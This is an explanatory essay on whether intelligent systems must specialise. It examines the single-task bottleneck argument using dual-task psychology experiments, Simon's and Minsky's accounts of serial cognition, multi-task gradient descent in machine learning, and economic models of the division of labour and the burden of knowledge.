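# Must intelligent systems specialise? The single-task bottleneck and the evidence from machine learning

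## The argument and the terms it uses

Specialisation is concentration on some tasks at the expense of others. Surgeons, firms, insects and chess programs all specialise. The usual explanation is that specialising has benefits, since practice makes a worker quicker and trade lets each worker buy what the others make. An old alternative explanation is that an intelligent system has few means of acting on the world and handles one demanding task at a time. Because of this limit, the single-task bottleneck, it can learn only a limited range of things well and has to concentrate on those.

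Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Part of it comes from research on attention and from psychology, where Herbert Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) described the human nervous system as a serial processor. Another part comes from economists, who explained how skill grows when people divide their labour. The rest comes from a dispute in 2025 and 2026 over whether any intelligence, human or artificial, should be called "general". Machine learning has made the question partly testable, since engineers can train one system on many tasks and measure how its performance on each changes.

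### The premises

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An intelligent system has few effectors. An effector is any part through which a system acts on the world, such as a hand, a voice, a robot arm or a software tool.
2. The system processes demanding tasks serially, one after another.
3. It learns a task by attending to it or by doing it.
4. Its time is finite.
5. Therefore it can learn only a limited range of tasks well, and must specialise.

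The scarcity of effectors gives a reason for serial work, because two courses of action that need the same limbs cannot both use them at once. *Human Consciousness*, a paper on why conscious events come one at a time, gives the example of a cat, which does not hunt and wash at the same time. Nor can anyone turn left and right together, however much the brain does in parallel. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, studied the problem in a table-top robot whose task imitates that of a hungry rat. Five programs compete to control the robot. One steers towards walls, another towards small cylinders that stand in for food, and each proposes its own speeds for the same two wheels. A good selection mechanism gives one program full control of the wheels. When the researchers raised the simulated level of dopamine,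 a brain chemical that affects this selection in animals, losing programs still influenced the robot's movements and distorted them.

This explains why a system takes one action at a time, but not yet why it should process only one thing at a time internally. A driver has a single steering wheel, but that alone would not prevent the driver from thinking through three routes at once.

There is good evidence that people think serially. Simon pointed out that "serial" means nothing without a unit, so he set the moment at a tenth of a second and took the thing processed to be a "chunk", a familiar symbol such as a digit or a short word. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The senses gather roughly a billion bits a second. When two tasks compete, the second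 waits, yet Zheng and Meister found no convincing account of which resource in the brain forces the wait. They estimate that the human prefrontal cortex alone has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies. Extending serial processing from people, where it is established, to every intelligent system is therefore a conjecture. One explanation they consider is that the limit comes from the evolution of animals with one body in one place. If so, a system with a different history need not share it.

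The third premise applies the limit of one task at a time to learning as well. Without it, a system might do one thing at a time and still learn many others in the background. Zheng and Meister looked for such background learning and found little. Their example is a kitten raised among vertical stripes. Its visual cortex adapts to line orientations spanning perhaps 40 degrees instead of 180, but adjusting fully means learning only log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

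A more serious gap seems to be that the premise specifies what a learner is working on, but not how many tasks that work improves. Learning one task can improve performance on another, which researchers call transfer. An hour of Latin, for example, may also improve a student's Italian. Machines also have another way around the bottleneck. As Griffiths (2020) notes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, engineers can copy the results of learning from one system to another, which gives the receiving system a skill it never practised.

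Finite time limits how much can be learned. Griffiths observes that a person must learn everything from well under a million hours of experience. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person taking in 10 bits a second for 100 years, without sleep, would receive about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. But a finite limit can still be very high. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person talking at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to produce as much.

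The four premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because they leave out how far the tasks overlap. Suppose each of ten crafts takes 5,000 hours to learn and a person has 20,000 hours. If the crafts share nothing, that person can master four. If 3,000 of the 5,000 hours go on lessons common to all ten, the person needs those lessons only once and each craft then takes another 2,000 hours, so eight crafts fit into 19,000 hours. If learning one craft interferes with another, which researchers call negative transfer, the number drops below four. The four premises are the same in all three cases.

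A stranger case comes from statistics, where joint learning can help even when the tasks have nothing in common. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) favour specialised systems but treat Stein's paradox fairly. This theorem shows that estimating three or more unrelated quantities together can give a lower expected total squared error than estimating them one by one. Only the total improves, so a particular estimate may get worse. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out, the theorem also ignores how much computation is needed, and an argument from finite resources depends on that amount.

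The argument also needs a reason to go deep. Its premises allow a learner with 20,000 hours to put 2,000 into each of the ten crafts and be mediocre at all of them. To get from "cannot master everything" to "must specialise", one has to add that mastery of a few things is worth more than passable skill at many. That is often true, but a shortage of time does not favour specialists in every setting. According to *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?*, a paper on the ecology of specialisation, species with little time to search cannot be choosy about food or habitat and become generalists for that reason, although search time is not the same as learning time.

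### Four meanings of "specialise"

Specialisation can be inborn, as when a plant-eating insect's body confines it to a few kinds of plant. It can also lie in acquired knowledge, or at least in which knowledge an animal acquires. Many species of bee feed from a wide range of flowers, yet each bee keeps to one flower species during a foraging trip. *Extensive loss of forage diversity in social bees owing to flower constancy* suggests that this habit may spare the bee the time and mental load of learning to work several kinds of flower.

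The parts within a system can also specialise. A firm that sells a single service still has accountants, sales staff and a personnel office. Specialisation can be a division of labour between systems too. The standard example is Adam Smith's pin factory, where workers share out the eighteen operations needed to make a pin.

The bottleneck argument applies to some of these four much more than to others. Its premises are about learning, so it applies most directly to acquired knowledge. If it is right, it explains the bee's trip but has no bearing on the broad diet of the species. People are similar. *Trophic Position of the Species and Site Trophic State Affect Diet Niche* reports the label "generalist specialist" for the genus *Homo*, which can generalise as a species and specialise as individuals. An observer also cannot infer the habits of individuals from those of the group. A population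 with a broad diet may consist of individual specialists, individual generalists, or a mixture, as *Individual Specialization in a Generalist Apex Predator*, a study of leopard seals, explains.

The argument implies almost nothing about a system's internal parts, because a system that acts serially might be uniform inside or divided into many small parts. Griffiths treats division of labour as a way round the limit. People who join together can each concentrate on less and so learn from more data, and the group comes to know more than any member could.

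How we classify each of these cases depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the system and how finely we divide tasks. The pin factory is a division of labour between workers, but if we treat the factory as the system, the workers are its specialised internal parts. To illustrate the second choice, El-Mhamdi and colleagues imagine a language model that translates messages on a social media platform, and ask whether its task is "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". The model looks very general on the first description and very narrow on the last. They count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, so the firm with one service is a specialist even if its internal work is varied.

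### How strong is "must"?

The claim that intelligent systems must specialise can mean that the alternative is logically impossible. It is impossible in the invented example, where ten crafts take 5,000 hours each with no overlap, so nobody can master all ten in 20,000 hours. But this follows only if the assumptions about time and overlap hold. One real system that met the premises and learned everything well would refute the claim.

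More often, "must" means that specialising is the best course under given constraints. For example, an animal that can eat many foods may wait for the best one when it has time to look, but it can still switch to others later. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also use "must" in this sense in their title, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that a system which directs finite energy at a limited set of tasks can reasonably be expected to outperform one that spreads the same energy over an unlimited set, where each task's share shrinks towards zero. This is advice on how to build AI. On their argument, someone could build a generalist, but it would do worse. A generalist that matched the specialists with the same energy would be evidence against their argument, but one that needed a hundred times as much energy to beat them would not.

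Sometimes the word means only that specialists are common. In the field study *Pollen collection by the western honeybee and common eastern bumble bee*, 87 per cent of the honeybees that gathered pollen kept to one type, as did 62 per cent of the bumble bees. Such a regularity can hold despite many exceptions, and it may not strengthen with practice. In *A spatial network analysis of resource partitioning between bumblebees*, an experiment with artificial flowers in a flight cage, bees concentrated less on particular flowers as they gained experience.

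### Some machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, and these numbers are its parameters. Large models have billions of them or more. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction fell short of the token that actually came next. The training program then calculates the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the direction and steepness in which a small change would raise the loss, and it shifts each parameter slightly the opposite way. This procedure is gradient descent. With θ for the parameters, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for its gradient and η for the size of the step, one update is

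θ_new = θ_old − η ∇*L*(θ_old).

Training repeats the update a very large number of times.

*L* is normally an average over a batch of examples, and a batch can mix tasks. It might hold a paragraph of French, a computer program and a proof in geometry. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a single update draws on all three. The system still processes batches one after another, but it learns from the tasks within a batch together. The bottleneck argument's premise that a system learns from one demanding task at a time therefore fails for this kind of training.

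Scarcity returns because the tasks share parameters and may require different changes to them. Suppose the French example alone would raise a parameter by 3 units and the program alone would lower it by 1. A batch containing both averages these changes and raises the parameter by 1, which is too small an increase for the French example and a move in the wrong direction for the program. When tasks require compatible changes, the common parameters come to hold a shared representation, an internal encoding of information that several tasks use, but severe enough conflict results in negative transfer.

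### The rival views

Participants in the debate disagree about different steps of the argument. On the bottleneck view, all four premises hold, and working on one task at a time forces any intelligent system to specialise in what it knows. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that finite time, energy and memory favour specialists even among systems that work on many things in parallel, so their argument does not depend on a bottleneck. Others hold that a finite system can still be general. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, argues that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A fourth view is that specialisation occurs within a single system, as in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so a broad system can have narrow parts.

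## Why a mind with one body does one thing at a time

The bottleneck argument holds only if serial work is more than a human peculiarity. Its supporters can defend this premise by arguing that a mind whose parts depend on each other needs a coordinator, and that the coordinator must work serially. They can also argue from the body, which has only a few limbs that must serve every purpose in turn.

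### Simon's coordinator

Simon started from the span of attention, which he put at about seven chunks at a time. Anything more interesting takes a long sequence of steps, each lasting a tenth of a second. Memorising one pair of nonsense syllables takes around 30 seconds, and little else happens in that time. Simon granted that some mental processes need no attention, so his claim covers only those that do.

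The span of attention is a fact about people, but Simon's second argument is meant to apply more widely. Suppose a system has two components, C₁ and C₂, which run at the same time and need each other's results. C₁ stores its results in a memory M₁, and C₂ stores its results in M₂. From time to time, each component reads the other's memory.

Suppose C₁ steers a walking animal while C₂ keeps track of obstacles, and C₁ reads in M₂ that the path is clear. If a rock has rolled into the path since C₂ wrote that entry, the animal walks into it. C₁ therefore needs some indication of how old the entry is, and the more often the two components exchange results, the more exact their timing has to be. Some system must coordinate them, and Simon concluded that it "will itself be a serially organized system". His example was patting one's head while rubbing one's stomach, which people can do only under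 a single program that synchronises both movements.

This is a good argument for a serial coordinator, but C₁ and C₂ still run side by side. The argument also depends on how closely the components are connected. Two components that never read each other's memories need no coordinator, and two that exchange results once an hour hardly need one. Simon's argument relies partly on how the body works. He thought people need a great deal of coordination because most behaviour uses a large part of the senses and muscles at once.

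### Sharing one body

In *Mental Proto-Specialists*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky imagines building an artificial animal by giving each of its needs a separate small mind, or "proto-specialist", with its own organs for sensing and acting. The animal could do many things at once, but it would have to carry and feed a dozen sets of heads, hands and feet, which would get in each other's way. Most animals avoid this by having all their proto-specialists share one set of organs, so needs that would use those organs in conflicting ways have to take turns.

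Minsky makes an exception for swarms of ants and bees, which he regards as single individuals with many bodies. A swarm can do many things at once because its organs move around freely. If he is right to count a swarm as one individual, the premise that an intelligent system has few effectors is already false for some animals.

Minsky also says that the proto-specialists can share what they learn, which gives less support to the bottleneck argument. An animal has to find its way around obstacles whether it is looking for food, warmth or company, so although it pursues these goals one at a time, what it learns from one can help with the others. He expects that most of the mechanisms needed for any very ambitious goal can be shared with most other goals.

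In 1987 the psychologists Allport and Neumann separately used the limits of the body to explain attention. They proposed that people attend selectively because only some information is useful for guiding a given action. This account, known as "selection for action", differs from the usual one, in which people attend selectively because the brain cannot process everything.

The philosopher Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, develops this view with the example of someone who sees a football and a basketball and can kick either ball with either leg. There are four possible kicks, and the person can make only one at a time. This is an instance of what Wu calls the Many-Many Problem, in which someone has many things to respond to and many ways to respond, and must select one pairing before acting. Even if the person's brain could process everything needed for all four kicks at once, the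 person would still have to select one, so a shortage of processing is not needed to explain why attention is selective.

Selection for action is a strong argument for serial behaviour but a weaker one for serial thought. The kicker, like the driver with one steering wheel, could still consider several options at once. Wu extends the account to mental actions, such as recalling the capital of Germany, which requires a person to use what they remember about Germany and ignore what they remember about France. This example shows that recall must be selective, but recall doesn't depend on a body part that can do only one thing at a time, so the example doesn't show why a mind couldn't recall both capitals together.

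*Procedural Control Versus Resources as Potential Origins of Human Hyper Selectivity* (2021), a review that updates Allport and Neumann's view, offers a reason that does apply to thought. People need to check whether each step in a mental procedure has worked, and focusing on one thing helps them check. The review supports this with cases where people are more selective than any obvious shortage would require. A pianist can press two keys at once with two hands. But if an experimenter asks people to press with one index finger for the letter A and with the other for T, a T displayed beside the A slows their response to the A, because the instruction has made two compatible movements into alternatives. The review concedes, however, that there may be no convincing criterion for deciding whether a given case of selectivity is useful or forced.

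### What happens when two tasks collide

Psychologists can measure how much doing two things at once slows people down to within a few milliseconds (thousandths of a second). In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Shortly afterwards, a shape appears and the participant presses the key that goes with it. The experimenter varies the gap between the two signals, often from about 50 milliseconds to one second, and records how long each response takes.

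The first response is often about as fast as usual. The second becomes slower as the gap between the two signals shrinks, until each millisecond taken off the gap adds about one millisecond to the second reaction time. Telford reported this slowing in 1931 and named it the psychological refractory period, after the brief interval in which a nerve cell that has just fired will not normally fire again. *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001) notes that tasks like the tone and the shape have produced delays of more than 200 milliseconds.

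A bottleneck between perception and movement would explain the pattern. Divide each task into perceiving the signal, choosing the response and making it, and call the durations of these stages *P*, *C* and *M*. Let *d* be the gap between the signals. Suppose that perceiving and moving can overlap with anything, but that a person can choose only one response at a time. The second reaction time is then

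RT₂ = max(*P*₂, *P*₁ + *C*₁ − *d*) + *C*₂ + *M*₂.

The first term, the time before the second choice can start, is the longer of the time needed to perceive the second signal and the time from that signal until the first choice is finished. Suppose that in both tasks perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 200 and moving 100. If the signals are one second apart, the second response takes 400 milliseconds. If they are 50 milliseconds apart, the first choice ends 250 milliseconds after the second signal appears, so the second response takes 550 milliseconds.

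Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller. A customer who dawdles at the window delays the next customer too, but one who dawdles afterwards, while counting the money, does not. The formula gives the same result, since *M*₁ does not appear in it. Pashler and Christian tested this by having people respond to the first signal with either one keypress or three. The three keypresses took 489 milliseconds longer than the one, but delayed the second response by only 64 milliseconds.

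The next customer can also fill in a deposit slip slowly while waiting and still leave at the same time. Similarly, in the experiments, making the second signal fainter, and so slower to perceive, delayed the response less when the gap between signals was short. But extra time at the window always makes the customer leave later by the same amount. When McCann and Johnston made the second choice harder by shuffling which key went with which shape, responses took about 60 milliseconds longer whether the gap was short or long, as expected if the extra time falls within the bottleneck.

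These results indicate that the delay arises when people choose a response, and other experiments indicate that it also arises when they retrieve something from memory. Much of perception is not delayed. People searched a display for a green T almost as accurately while responding to a tone as they did when the two tasks were well separated in time. Human processing is therefore serial in some stages and parallel in others.

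The delay also occurs when the two responses use different parts of the body. Pashler reports it for hand and voice, hand and foot, voice and foot, and hand and eye. A shortage of limbs alone does not easily explain serial thought, because speaking does not interfere with moving a foot. Limbs can cause a separate bottleneck. When one hand is pressing a series of keys, a response with the other hand usually waits until the series is over, but this plays little part in the ordinary experiment. The evolutionary explanation that Zheng and Meister consider might cover these cases too, but the experiments do not test it.

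If the limit lies in choosing what to do, adding more ways to act should not help much. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with a vast number of channels might eventually convey information at about the speed of a phone call. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on such implants, points out that existing estimates of human information rates all come from people acting through their natural bodies.

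### Can practice remove the delay?

Schumacher and colleagues thought earlier experiments had encouraged people to be cautious by telling them which task to put first. They gave eight students two tasks of equal priority, and later excluded one student who made too many errors. In one task, the students heard a low, medium or high tone and said "one", "two" or "three". In the other, they saw a circle in one of three positions and pressed the matching key. When both signals came, they came at the same time. The researchers paid bonuses for fast, correct responses.

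In the second session, when students first did both tasks at once, they responded to the tone 121 milliseconds more slowly than when they did that task alone. The difference fell to 57 milliseconds in the third session, 32 in the fourth and 11 in the fifth. Over the same sessions, the difference for the keypress fell from 46 milliseconds to 4. Neither remaining difference was statistically significant, and each student had by then performed each task only 2,064 times.

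The researchers then gave the same students the traditional instructions, with the tone first and the keypress second, and the delay came back. They concluded that the delay had come from a cautious way of scheduling the tasks. But a bottleneck could produce the same results. After practice, the keypress took 279 milliseconds on its own and the spoken response took 445. When the signals came together, students may have finished choosing the key before they were ready to choose the word, so neither choice had to wait. Putting the tone first would make the two choices overlap, and a bottleneck would then delay the keypress.

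A third experiment addressed this objection by making the keypress task harder, so that the two tasks took about equally long. After six sessions, five of the eleven new participants had almost no delay, averaging 14 milliseconds across the two tasks. Four others still averaged 171 milliseconds. This is good evidence that some people can come close to doing both tasks at full speed, but weaker evidence that they choose two responses simultaneously, because practice may also shorten the time it takes to choose. If choosing takes only 50 milliseconds, waiting for another choice to finish delays a response by at most 50 milliseconds, and usually by less.

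Later studies have mostly found that some interference remains. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) identified features of earlier experiments that could have hidden interference, and found statistically significant interference in two experiments designed to reduce those features. Ruthruff, Hazeltine and Remington (2006) found remaining interference in all four of their experiments. They note that it is especially large when the stimulus and response are an unusual pairing, such as pressing a key in response to a sound, and they treat whether a lasting bottleneck causes it as a separate question.

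Schubert, Liepelt and Strobach returned to the question in 2025 and gave participants up to 12 days of practice, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. Participants indicated the size of a circle with their right hand while saying whether a tone was high, medium or low. They became much faster, but the researchers concluded that the mental processes still did not run completely in parallel. Even very small changes to the tasks made people slower and less accurate. The researchers think the brain learns to order its steps so that they no longer interfere, and that a new task disrupts this order.

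The disagreement is now over a few milliseconds in highly practised tasks, which matter less to the bottleneck argument than the large drop that came before them. Its premise is about demanding tasks, and practice can make a task much less demanding. Someone who has learned one skill well may have more attention left for another.

### Does capacity run out?

None of this explains why choosing should be serial. Hommel (2020) argues in *Dual-Task Performance* that more than a century of research has produced no widely accepted explanation of when, how and why doing two tasks at once makes people worse at them. Some researchers say that people have a limited mental resource to divide between tasks. Hommel replies that nobody has identified this resource, and that it is almost circular to explain a limited ability to do several tasks by a limited capacity. He similarly objects that proposing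 a bottleneck in choosing responses locates the delay but doesn't explain how it arises.

Hommel also questions whether doing one thing at a time is a defect. He cites simulations by Miller, Ulrich and Rolke in which working in parallel was more efficient only in a few special circumstances. To see how working serially can be more efficient, suppose a worker has two jobs that each take an hour. If the worker does both together at half speed, both are finished after two hours. If the worker does them in turn, one is finished after an hour and the other still after two. So even a system that can divide its capacity might do best to work on one task at a time.

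*Imagine No Resources* (2026) rejects the idea of limited capacity more thoroughly. People usually do worse when they have more to attend to, and psychologists have taken this as evidence that capacity runs out. The article's author shows that models with unlimited capacity can produce the same effects. In the proposed alternative, attention is a process of choice with two parts. "Gain control" multiplies the signals that matter for the current goal, and "normalisation" limits each signal in relation to the others. In a simple version, if signal *i* has strength *s*ᵢ and gain *g*ᵢ, its share is

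*g*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σⱼ *g*ⱼ*s*ⱼ.

Four equally strong signals each have a share of one quarter. Tripling the gain on one raises its share to one half, and adding four more signals of the original strength would then lower it to three tenths. The share falls because selection compares each signal with all the others, even though nothing has been used up.

Shares with a fixed total differ from limited capacity in what causes the limit. In *Imagine No Resources*, the limit comes from having to choose between alternatives, so a bigger brain with the same choice to make would still face it.

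Moulton, Rudie and colleagues (2023), in *Capacity Limits Lead to Information Bottlenecks in Ongoing Rapid Motor Behaviors*, defend the idea that capacity is limited. They had people use both hands to hit virtual objects that came towards them faster and faster until they could not keep up. Harder versions used smaller paddles and quicker objects, or added shapes to avoid. Performance fell in the harder versions, and it fell most among the most skilled players, while some of the weakest did as well as they had in the easier version. The researchers explain this by a limited pool of resources, such as attention, that the brain can move to wherever the bottleneck is. Models with unlimited capacity can also produce the general fall in performance, but the larger loss among the best players is a more specific result that a theory without limited resources would also have to explain.

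How a different system might escape the limit depends on which explanation is right. More processing capacity might help if a shortage of it forces tasks to be done one at a time, and more bodies might help if the cause is having only one body to direct. Another explanation, from research on neural networks, is that tasks have to take turns when they share internal representations.

### Many goals, one at a time

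Simon's paper gives a reason not to assume that a system that does one thing at a time can do only a few kinds of things. He wrote it partly in reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs lacked the "multiplicity of motives" behind nearly all human activity. Simon agreed that the programs of the time seemed single-minded, but denied that this was because they did one thing at a time.

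A serial system can put its goals in a queue. If an animal becomes thirsty while it is eating, it can finish eating and then drink. This works for any number of needs as long as meeting them all takes, on average, a small fraction of the time available. The animal must also feel each need early enough to meet it. Hunger, for example, has to begin well before the body's stores run out, to leave time to find food. Needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, can have a fixed place in a cycle.

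A system that pursues one goal at a time needs ways to stop, or one goal could keep the others waiting for ever. Simon's system can stop when it reaches the goal, when the result is good enough, when it has spent too long, or when it has tried a set of methods and all have failed. It must also be able to interrupt itself in an emergency, so some process has to check for danger while the main work goes on, either in parallel or by switching back and forth very quickly. Simon identified this interrupting mechanism with much of what people call emotion.

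A system can also test one action against several criteria. Simon's example is a gentleman who wants his dinner cooked, legally obtained and eaten with a knife and fork while he is suitably dressed. A single meal can satisfy all these conditions. Chess programs of the 1960s were also serial, but they evaluated moves by the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and how much the moves would restrict the opponent.

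Learning can combine tasks in a similar way. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to watch the road. Simon suggests that, with practice, the cyclist replaces this stopping and starting with a single program for talking while keeping balance.

A system that works serially can do only one task at a time, but it can still do many kinds of task over a longer period. For example, a student who studies mathematics on Monday and French on Tuesday can learn both.

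## How doing one task at a time limits what can be learned

When a student studies both mathematics and French, each hour of French leaves one less hour for mathematics. Whether this forces the student to specialise depends on how skill grows with study and how the student later uses that skill.

Suppose a learner has *T* hours for study and spends *t*ᵢ of them on task *i*, so that

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ = *T*.

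This equation expresses the bottleneck, since every hour counts towards one task only. Skill at a task depends on the hours spent on it and runs from 0 for a complete beginner to 1 for perfect mastery. A convenient curve is

*f*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/2000),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and *e* is about 2.718. Every 2,000 hours of study closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap to mastery. The curve has no data behind it, but it has the familiar property that beginners improve quickly and experts slowly.

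Let *T* be 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time study. A learner who spends all of it on one task reaches a skill of 0.993. A learner who divides it equally among ten tasks spends 1,000 hours on each and reaches 0.39 in each.

This curve rises too fast for some skills. Herbert Simon and the psychologist William Chase estimated in 1973 that a chess master had spent very roughly 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. Replacing the 2,000 in the formula with 10,000 lowers the specialist's skill to 0.63 and that of the learner of ten tasks to 0.095, so the specialist's skill is almost seven times as high, compared with two and a half times on the original curve. But masters may have spent more hours than they needed. Chess players also compete with each other, so the hours it takes to become a master can rise because rivals study more.

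### Study time alone favours breadth

Ten skills at 0.39 add up to 3.9, compared with the specialist's 0.993. If the goal is total skill, the learner of ten tasks does about four times better, and would do better still by spreading the hours over more tasks. A hundred tasks at 100 hours each give a skill of 0.049 apiece, or 4.9 in total. The total rises because study has diminishing returns. On this curve, the first hour spent on a new task adds 148 times as much skill as one more hour on a task the learner has already studied for 10,000 hours.

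Learning a hundred crafts for 100 hours each sounds absurd, partly because the curve shows some skill from the first hour, whereas newcomers usually have to learn a field's jargon and basic tools before they can do anything useful in it. If this takes 500 hours in every craft, the learner of a hundred crafts gains no skill in any of them. Total skill is then highest with six crafts, at about 0.44 each, which is still more than the learner of one craft achieves.

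Some work also has a minimum standard. Few patients would accept a surgeon with a skill of 0.39. If every task requires a skill of at least 0.9, each takes about 4,600 hours on the original curve, so 10,000 hours are enough for only two. A standard this high is enough to force people to specialise. But where partial skill has partial value, limited study time is no reason to stop at one or two tasks.

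### Using one skill at a time

The bottleneck also affects output once the learner starts work, because someone who does one task at a time uses only one skill in any given hour. The specialist works every hour at 0.993, and the generalist works at 0.39 whichever skill the hour requires. If a perfect worker makes one unit an hour, over 30,000 working hours the specialist makes about 29,800 units and the generalist about 11,800.

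A worker who could use all ten skills at once would make 3.9 units an hour, about four times as many as the specialist. So specialisation wins in this example more because of the limit on using skills than because of the limit on learning them. The premises of the bottleneck argument mention serial processing mainly as a limit on learning, so they seem to emphasise the wrong limit.

The economist Sherwin Rosen emphasised in *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983) that learning a skill takes a fixed investment, however much the skill is later used. A surgeon who trains for 10,000 hours has trained ten hours for every hour of surgery if she later operates for 1,000 hours, but only 20 minutes if she operates for 30,000. The return on training therefore rises with use, and people with only one skill can use it all the time.

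Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, use a similar idea in a model of how workers organise themselves. Workers divide their time on each task between learning and working. Their output is the hours they work multiplied by their hourly productivity, which in one version is proportional to the hours of learning raised to a power *a*. A worker with *T* hours for the task produces the most by spending a share *a*/(1 + *a*) of them on learning, and output is then proportional to *T*¹⁺ᵃ.

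If *a* is one half, the worker should spend a third of the time learning. Learning has diminishing returns, since quadrupling the hours spent on it only doubles productivity. But doubling the total time for the task multiplies output by about 2.8, because the worker puts in twice as many hours and is more productive in each. Concentrating on one task is therefore worthwhile despite the diminishing returns to learning.

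Becker and Murphy model specialisation in acquired knowledge, and assume that all workers start out identical. A surgeon in their model has no special gift for surgery and becomes better at it than other doctors by concentrating on it. They accept that people differ from birth, but think the differences produced by specialising are far more important.

My example with 10,000 hours would be unfair to generalists if people also learn while they work, as most do.

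Suppose every working hour also counts as an hour of practice. A generalist who rotates among the ten jobs gains 3,000 hours in each, and skill rises from 0.39 to 0.86 over the 30,000 hours, averaging about 0.69. The specialist has almost nothing left to learn and stays close to 1. Specialists still produce about 46 per cent more, compared with about two and a half times as much when nobody learns on the job. A long working life therefore reduces the specialist's advantage, as long as workers keep learning and there is a limit to how skilled they can become.

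### Why specialists need exchange

A system that has to meet all its own needs does better with breadth, even if it can do only one thing at a time, because no single skill supplies everything it needs. Suppose a person living alone needs equal amounts of ten goods, and each good requires a different one of the ten skills. A specialist makes 29,800 units of one good and none of the other nine. A generalist spends 3,000 working hours on each good and makes 1,180 units of each, not counting any improvement from practice on the job.

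Exchange reverses this. If ten people each master a different craft and share what they make, each gets 2,980 units of every good. Smaller groups can also divide the crafts among themselves.

| People in the group | Crafts each person learns | Hours of study per craft | Skill in each craft | Units of each good per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.39 | 1,180 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.63 | 1,896 |
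| 5 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.92 | 2,754 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 2,980 |

Most of the gain from working in a group comes from the first few members. Finding one partner raises what each person has by about 61 per cent, while going from a group of five to a group of ten adds only 8 per cent. If organising the larger group takes enough extra effort, its members would be better off learning two crafts each.

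Becker and Murphy think that the cost of coordinating a team usually limits specialisation. In larger teams, each member gets a smaller share of the product and has more reason to shirk. Members can also hold up the work to demand a bigger share, or mislead each other about what they are doing. If *B*(*n*) is the output per person in a team of *n* and *C*(*n*) is the coordination cost per person, the best team size maximises *B*(*n*) − *C*(*n*).

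When *a* is one half in their model, output per person grows with the square root of the team's size, *n*. If coordination reduces each person's output by a tenth of a unit for every member of the team, net output per person is √*n* − *n*/10, which is highest with 25 members. If that reduction doubles, the best team has only six members. Each member then covers about four times as many tasks, although nobody's ability to learn has changed.

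A paediatrician who treated only one disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors to find out. Most paediatricians therefore treat many diseases. Those who specialise tend to work on conditions such as cancer and liver disease, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat.

Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits the division of labour. Becker and Murphy reply that any large city has many paediatricians, translators and copy editors with almost the same skills. If market size were the only limit, they could divide their work further. Becker and Murphy make the same argument about Smith's pin factory, since several factories made pins in England at the time and could have merged to divide the work more finely. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, and they admit that their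 examples can be read differently. For instance, translators who seem interchangeable may differ in quality or serve separate local markets.

Exchange also lets specialists choose their work. Suppose jobs of all ten kinds arrive at random and the worker has to attempt every one. The specialist works at 0.993 in one hour out of ten and at zero in the rest, which averages 0.099, well below the generalist's 0.39. The specialist does better only if at least 40 per cent of the jobs are in their own craft. An animal alone in the wild, or a robot alone in a house, may be more like this worker than like a surgeon in a city hospital.

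### The growing burden of knowledge

When there is more to learn, 10,000 hours of study achieve less. Suppose the growth of knowledge raises the preliminary study each craft requires from the 500 hours in the example to 1,000. Someone learning ten crafts would then spend all 10,000 hours on preliminaries and gain no usable skill, while a specialist would still have 9,000 hours to develop skill in one craft.

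In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argues that something similar is happening to inventors, because each generation may have to learn more than the last before it can add anything new. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by choosing a narrower field. Those who choose a narrower field can do less alone, so they depend more on teams, and Jones expects this to slow economic growth.

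Jones tested the argument by combining patent records with the ages of 55,000 inventors. Over time, inventors were older at their first invention, worked in larger teams and specialised more, which he judged by how often they switched fields. These trends held across a wide range of technologies. In a working paper of the same title, Jones (2005) tested six predictions of the theory and found evidence consistent with all of them. He suggests that the theory can also explain why doctorates take longer and why academics collaborate more.

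Each trend could have other causes. Becker and Murphy's model implies that teams will also grow and specialists will become narrower if coordination gets easier, as it might when travel and communication improve. Easier coordination does not obviously explain why inventors start later, though. If anything, people who can leave more of the work to colleagues should start sooner. The rise in age at first invention therefore supports Jones more than the rise in team size does, although employers who demand more qualifications could also cause it.

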